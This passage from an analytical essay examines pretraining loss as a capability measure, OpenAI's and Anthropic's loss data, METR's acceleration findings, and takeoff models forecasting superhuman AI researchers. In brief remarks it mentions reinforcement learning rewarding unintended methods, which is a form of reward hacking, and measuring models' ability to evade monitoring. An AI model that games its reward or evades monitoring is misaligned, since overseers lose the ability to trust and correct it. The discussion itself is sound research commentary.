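The same fall in loss can therefore be a large or small step toward perfect prediction, depending on the floor. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 closes 13% of the gap if the floor is 0.50 and 40% if it is 0.70. Without knowing the floor, a reader of a loss chart can't tell which percentage is closer.

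Loss also helps define effective compute, the unit in which forecasters count compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that new methods halved the compute needed to predict text equally well about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the factor of 3 that Genewein and colleagues use for algorithmic efficiency in their estimate of effective compute.

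This splits the ability increment into two questions: how much another order of magnitude of effective compute lowers the loss, and how much ability the lower loss adds. Developers have good formulas for the first, but the second is much harder to answer.

### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured all 13 on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the last column below converts each to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token:

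| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that OpenAI did not name | about 0.76 | 47% |

According to Pachocki, the model with a pretraining loss of 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

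The fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would be the same size as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Equal falls need not bring equal gains in ability, so this comparison makes the forecast sound more precise than it is. A loss of 0.69 would mean that the model typically gives the correct token a 50% chance, but there is no reason to expect anything special at that value.

### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of these figures, fits two straight lines to the losses by release date. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speedup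 range from four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

The first line averages two quite different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Much of the contrast with 2026 therefore comes from how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before then.

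In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this pause explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also catch up on compute with a few larger training runs. On this account, the steep line reflects delayed gains arriving together, so it is a poor guide to how fast loss will fall next.

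The forecasts differ a lot. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, if the model at 0.76 marks the end of that period. Getting from 0.76 into Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 would take:

- five or six months at the 2026 rate
- one and a half to two years at the average rate since GPT-4
- roughly three years or more at the rate METR found before 2026.

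Others suspect that the break is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96 even though the total error is the same. Such a change could have hidden some progress around 2024. It would not explain a fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

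The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the test text is code and that newer models train more heavily on code, so their loss may have fallen further there than elsewhere. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked something similar on 19 open-weight models. Their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material correlated strongly, which weakens Ord's objection. But losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as closely, and OpenAI's test text comes from a single codebase. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but can't rule it out.

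Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The apparent acceleration at a second company makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's test produced the whole acceleration. The less clear change at Anthropic also fits gw's explanation, since a company that had not fallen behind would have had less catching up to do.

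### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replies that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes.

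First, loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage gives several of Kaplan's examples, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 on the index at nearly the same loss.

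Second, developers can change the loss through their choice of training methods or test format. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. A subtler version would be harder to catch. If a model gave the correct token a probability of only 1 in 10,000 at one place in every 50, those places alone would add 0.18 to its loss, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. A company would have a reason to make its loss look high if it were under a limit, or low if it wanted to impress investors.

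Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, including methods the developer did not intend.

Ivanov's work helps to show how much progress would continue under such a limit. He estimated how the 19 open-weight models' scores on the public index depend on their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this carried over to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would put more effort into methods the limit did not cover.

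Kaplan therefore wants to combine measures of overall ability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Measures of overall ability are subject to the ceiling problems that loss avoids.

### From loss to abilities

Ivanov's formula comes closest, among these results, to a rule that forecasters could use to convert loss into abilities. It explains 90% of the variation in index scores among the models he used to fit it. But it requires a release date as well as a loss, because developers keep improving the methods they apply after pretraining. He also fitted it only to open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026.

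Kaplan's examples offer a rough test. In three comparisons the loss stayed about the same, so Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year should roughly predict the rise in the index:

| Comparison | Months between releases | Predicted rise | Actual rise (AECI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | 4 | 15.5 |
| o1 to o3 | 4 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 5 | 10 |

Each time, the actual rise was two to four times the predicted one. The test isn't entirely fair, since a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on the public one. GPT-4o was also not a reasoning model, and Ivanov's data can't include the gain from switching to reasoning. But o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, and the formula still predicts much too small a rise.

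Loss and the index also diverged in 2026. If loss largely determined ability, a sevenfold acceleration should have produced an obvious jump in ability. Techkoll reports that METR sees no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. The best score on Epoch AI's index did rise by 20 points in the year to November 2026, against a trend of 14, but that is only about 1.4 times as fast.

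METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest an explanation in a research note of 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Pachocki's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity is consistent with this. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of these tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Training a model to notice and correct its mistakes could have a similar effect without making it better at predicting code. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than METR's reports.

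Even for base models alone, an average over all tokens can hide improvement on the ones that matter. Suppose a written proof has 1,000 tokens and only one reveals the key idea. If a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50%, its loss on the proof falls by only 0.004. The same fall could come from slightly better guesses at punctuation, which would not help prove a theorem. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large gain in ability or almost none.

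The abilities that Pachocki links to particular losses are also weaker evidence because OpenAI first saw what its model could do in mathematics and then recorded the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, says nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Also, o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, so the results at a loss of 0.76 may depend as much on that model's later training as on its loss.

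More published pairs would help somewhat. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute in place of dates, which would show how much each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss. Companies could also measure their models on a shared text. Each now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

None of this would show what happens at losses that no model has reached. A rule that converts loss into index points has to be checked against index scores, which become unreliable once models reach the ceiling of the hardest benchmarks. Loss can keep falling after that, but calibrating it would require another measure of ability that still works beyond the best experts. Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 could provide a better test than the earlier levels if OpenAI named the problems it expected a model in that window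 to solve before training it.

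## Takeoff models: extending the trend past the best experts

Takeoff forecasts depend on how much ability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds once AI systems are better than the best experts. Nobody has measured this, so forecasters estimate a trend from systems at or below expert level and extend it upwards.

Takeoff models describe a loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research increases effective compute, and this makes the systems better at research. The loop can slow down because each further order of magnitude of effective compute takes more research to achieve, or because it adds less ability than the one before. The best-known models treat the growing difficulty of research in detail, but mostly hold the gain in ability from each order of magnitude constant or leave it out.

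### Davidson's gap ends at human level

Tom Davidson built the compute-centric model for the funder Open Philanthropy, which published it in 2023. In this model, takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

The central parameter is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute a developer needs to train the AI that can do everything than to train the one that can do 20%. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit of training compute.) Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a best guess of 10,000 and interpolates the compute needed for systems in between.

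The evidence for this number is thin. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews some of it. Brain sizes and neuron counts suggest that less and more intelligent people differ by under one order of magnitude in compute, which implies a small gap. But GPT-4 used about two orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and going from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them looks like a bigger step than going from GPT-3 to GPT-4. From considerations like these, Davidson arrived at a probability distribution from one to nine orders of magnitude, concentrated around four. If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, takeoff would last between one and nine years.

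The gap ends at a system that can do every cognitive task people do, so it contains no estimate of progress beyond the best experts. The scale also stops there, because it weights tasks by their economic value in the early 2020s. Finding a cancer that no radiologist can see was not part of anyone's job, so a system that learned to do it would not move up the scale.

### Forethought's software feedback loop

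Davidson later joined Forethought, a research institute that has studied a possible software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them more productive researchers, and progress speeds up without any new chips.

Forethought's key parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its 2025 estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based largely on how efficiency had risen with research effort in fields such as computer vision. Suppose AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

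| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When r is 1.2, ten doublings (about three orders of magnitude) take as long as six would at the original pace.

But r doesn't measure how much more capable those three orders of magnitude would make AI. Forecasting superintelligence requires that information, although the loop can run without it, since a lab with twice the efficiency can at least run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Forethought expresses its results as years of AI progress at the recent pace. That unit is sensible while AI is below expert level, but nobody has observed a year of ordinary progress that started from a system far above the best experts.

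### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that quantifies AI ability beyond that of the best human experts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a version of the model that predicts when AI will reach milestones from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which it defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

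In this model, research effort is the lab's experiment throughput multiplied by its research taste. Software efficiency grows with research effort, and a separate parameter sets how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. The model measures an AI's taste in human standard deviations above the median researcher, and this number rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. An exponential function converts it into a multiplier on research effort.

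The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), gives the median estimates of three of its members. The slopes are in standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace:

| Forecaster | Slope | Taste of the best researcher, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2.3 (previously 2.1) | 4 times (previously 3.7) |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 times |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 times |

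If taste follows a bell curve, the best of about 1,000 researchers is a little over three standard deviations above the median. Rounding that to three and using a multiplier of 4, the conversion is:

taste relative to the median researcher = 4^(standard deviations / 3)

At Kokotajlo's slope, an AI as good as the median researcher matches the best one after a year of progress at the 2025 pace. After two more years at that pace, it has 16 times the best researcher's taste. At Lifland's slope, the multiple is about 8. Redwood Research estimates 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude for human professions in general. If that applied here and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the multiple would be only 3.

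All of these slopes come from comparisons within the human range. Lifland raised his after seeing an unpublished test of research taste by P-Zero Research. Halstead reports the test's preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable results. This is good evidence that AI was approaching the experts quickly, but it is not evidence that the same slope continues above them.

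Above the human range, standard deviations also stop describing a position among people. If an ability follows a bell curve, about eight of the world's eight billion people are at least six standard deviations above the average, and probably nobody is seven above it. A level of ten standard deviations has meaning only through the exponential function, which the forecasters calibrated on the difference between median and top researchers.

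For the earlier part of the forecast, the group used to predict the automation of coding mainly from METR's time horizon, but its members could not tell which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, which doesn't have this problem. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift will be 2 in August 2026 and that full automation will come at an uplift of 20. (Uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes until the spring of 2028.

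Uplift has no human ceiling, and an uplift of 40 means the same thing whoever does the work, but the data on it are weak. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and according to the update, the employees may well be overestimating it.

### The update of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. They measured progress with the AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

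新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The article also reports METR's guess that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra speed of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

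They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Several methods produced similar dates for the superhuman researcher:

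| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Speed-ups reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

Most of the methods rely on data from one company over roughly the same period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also mostly cover progress up to expert level. The forecast of top-expert-dominating AI depends on the full model, which assumes that taste keeps rising at the same slope.

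The speed-up depends on how the index spaces models near the top of its scale, where benchmark scores are least informative. When METR recalculated the speed-up under other assumptions about benchmark difficulty, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's own contribution would range from 1.08 to 2.5. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including models from other developers lowers the total speed-up to 1.4.

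Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also depends a lot on unreleased models, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is short for recursive self-improvement) explains. Adding them raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic has since published data points for three internal models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

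Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli largely accepts METR's findings but argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. Forecasters disagree most about whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, and METR did not study that question.

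### Three continuations of the same data

An invented example shows how much the unmeasured part of the trend can matter. Suppose a system's ability has risen by one standard deviation of the expert range with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Over the last five tenfold increases, its score on a 200-question test rose from 50% to 99%, as in the logistic model. The test has reached its ceiling, and the developer then increases effective compute tenfold three more times.

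The table shows three ways ability could continue. The last column is for a system that started at the best researcher's level, and it uses the conversion from standard deviations to taste given above.

| Gain per tenfold increase | Next three gains | Total gain | Expected correct answers out of 200 | Research taste, relative to the best researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 199.9 | 4 times |
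| Halving | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | about 0.9 | 199.4 | 1.5 times |
| Doubling | 2, 4, 8 | 14 | 200.0 | about 645 times |

All three cases fit the earlier data perfectly, because they differ only after the ceiling. Later scores can't be used to distinguish them either, because the expected scores differ by less than one question. Distinguishing the constant case from the halving one would require about 2,000 questions of the same difficulty and an almost flawless answer key.

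The differences grow with each order of magnitude. The roughly six orders of magnitude that Redwood Research forecasts for the year after full automation would add 6 standard deviations in the constant case, just under 1 in the halving case and 126 in the doubling case. In a model where taste feeds back into research, gains in taste also affect how quickly the next order of magnitude arrives. A system with 1.5 times the best researcher's taste would speed up research only a little, so a lab in the halving case would probably take much longer to get through six orders of magnitude.

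Chess offers a precedent for gains that shrink at least as fast as in the pessimistic halving case. One chess program's rating gain from each doubling of search eventually fell by almost 90%. In the simpler game Hex, however, the gain from training compute stayed constant up to perfect play. The doubling case has less historical support, although it would follow if new abilities made each other more useful.

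ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, carried out a similar test on a model derived from the AI Futures Model. It divides research taste into two parts. One is the ability to tell which small-scale results will also hold in large training runs, which a lab can check quickly. The other is the ability to tell whether the measured gains will have real value, which is much harder to check. In ronbodkin's base case, the easily checked part improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace and the other by only 0.5.

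In this version, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029. Using 3 standard deviations for both parts moves the date to June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July. Changing a single slope therefore shifts the date by 20 months. The 0.5 and the assumption that both parts improve equally fast are judgments rather than measurements.

### How much compute is behind the trend

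The ability increment is a ratio, and the effective compute in its denominator is also uncertain. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to infer it from clues such as prices and chip supplies.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. backslashN writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that it includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for pretraining the Opus 4 models, considers a figure about four times lower. He also notes that the disclosure covers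 only "most" of the models, so the largest, such as Fable, could have used more than 10^26.

Overestimating every model's training compute by the same factor wouldn't affect the ability increment, which depends only on the growth in compute between models. But suppose outsiders overestimated only the newer of two models' compute, by a factor of four. An apparent tenfold increase would then be a 2.5-fold one. If the newer model scored 14 points higher, the gain per tenfold increase would be about 35 points instead of 14.

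According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that compute is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than outsiders expected. This makes estimates of algorithmic progress more important, but they differ widely.

Barnett (2025) cites the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Genewein and colleagues use. Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster than either figure implies. A commenter objects that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

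The table divides the Epoch Capabilities Index's rise of 14 points a year by the growth in effective compute that each estimate implies. One column uses Genewein and colleagues' figure of 3.75-fold yearly growth in training compute. The other shows the extreme case in which training compute does not grow and only algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Points per order of magnitude, training compute growing 3.75-fold | Points per order of magnitude, training compute constant |
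|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13 | 29 |
| 6-fold | 10 | 18 |
| 60-fold | 6 | 8 |

The same yearly progress on the index could therefore correspond to an ability increment of anywhere from 6 to 29 points. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. With training compute growing 3.75-fold, algorithms contribute 45% of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude, at the threefold rate and 58% at the sixfold rate, so the sixfold rate fits the post's estimate better.

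These uncertainties cancel out if a forecaster expects the same mix of growth to continue, because the trend is 14 points a year in every row. But they matter when a forecast assumes effective compute will grow much faster than before. If the six orders of magnitude come from one estimate of algorithmic progress and the points per order of magnitude from another, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

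Effective compute is also hard to define, because comparing the efficiency of two methods requires a measure of ability. The August update acknowledges this and adds that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". If two methods both produce full marks on every test, nobody can calculate how much more efficient one is. A benchmark ceiling can therefore hide growth in effective compute as well as growth in ability. Pretraining loss avoids this ceiling, but a definition based on loss would leave out most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

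Even with a good measure, a method's efficiency gain can vary with the amount of compute used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor as compute increases. A gain estimated on small models will be wrong for large ones, and the error could grow with each order of magnitude of compute.

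Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while it works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that allows more tokens per attempt can raise measured ability without more training, and a forecaster who looked only at training compute would misattribute the gain.

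The AI Futures Model reduces all of this to a fixed number of index points per order of magnitude of effective compute. In the model, the index can rise faster only if effective compute grows faster. But the recent acceleration at Anthropic could partly come from more ability per order of magnitude, which would lead to a different forecast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli suspects that more compute for experiments is a likely cause. If so, some of the acceleration could fade once the chip supply grows more slowly.

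### The case for extending the trend

The usual argument for extrapolation is that human level is not a special point for a machine. Training reduces a model's error or increases its reward in the same way whether the model is worse or better than the best person.

The evidence supports this fairly well. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the champions' level. Base models became better than people at predicting text years ago, and their loss has kept falling. The best models in TasteVal also kept improving as they overtook the experts. But their lead was still small when Jaffe and Sherburn measured it, so this result covers only the first step beyond the experts and is much weaker evidence about the sixth order of magnitude.

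Past trends are also less smooth than the argument suggests. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in Anthropic's version of it sped up again in late 2025. A forecaster who extended the line in early 2024 would have predicted about half the growth that Epoch AI later measured.

Both breaks were upward, and neither has an obvious connection to passing human experts. They are evidence against a barrier at human level, but also against assuming that a slope will stay constant because it has for a few years. A sudden rise can also have temporary causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests a much larger model. Such a jump in size brings forward gains that the developer can't repeat at the same rate.

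### The case against

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof that no person has ever written, and AI has settled several famous conjectures since the spring of 2026. Critics often argue that learning from data made by people might keep AI systems near human level, but this argument is weak where reality or a program can check the answer.

The argument is stronger for work that nobody can check quickly. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and ronbodkin cites the view that AI must work throughout the economy to learn much of what superintelligence needs. It may take years to learn whether a treatment plan or a business strategy worked. AI could still surpass the best doctors or managers, but waiting for results could limit how fast it improves. Extra compute would then add less ability in these fields than the trend in mathematics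 and software implies.

The evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. In chess, the rating gain from each doubling of compute shrank, but mostly at levels far above any human, and the growing number of draws makes the decline look larger than it is. At Anthropic, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to keep progress from accelerating further, although the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. These findings make a sudden stop at expert level unlikely, but gains could still decline gradually a few orders of magnitude later, where the choice between assuming constant gains and assuming halving gains matters most.

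Choosing the units is a more basic difficulty. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that someone can always redefine an axis to make a trend a straight line, but that this doesn't make the units right. The problem can be serious, as in TasteVal, where compute efficiency doubled almost five times as fast as the final score in the same attempts. A forecaster who assumes constant progress in one of these units is predicting accelerating or slowing progress in the other.

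The right unit depends on the purpose of the forecast, so more data would not show which one to use. Compute saved is a natural choice for forecasting the speed of AI research, and the number of patients who recover might be one for medicine. An extrapolation in units like these can at least be proved wrong by observation, unlike a claim that a system is 14 standard deviations above the best expert.

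The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that some tasks leave little room for improvement above trained people. Its examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since changed opinions on policy more than champion debaters could, but only with their advantage in speed and length. This is evidence against a general human-level limit on persuasion, but weaker evidence about the essay's persuasion example, because people can agree with a policy proposal without acting against their own interests.

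Forecasting accuracy must have some limit, since a war or an election can depend on chance events that no intelligence could foresee. Whether the best human forecasters are already close to that limit has to be determined separately for each kind of event. Where they are, more compute will add almost nothing to forecasting scores, even while it adds a great deal in mathematics. A takeoff model with a single slope for all abilities can't represent this difference. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but no system can be much better than the best humans at a task they already do almost perfectly.
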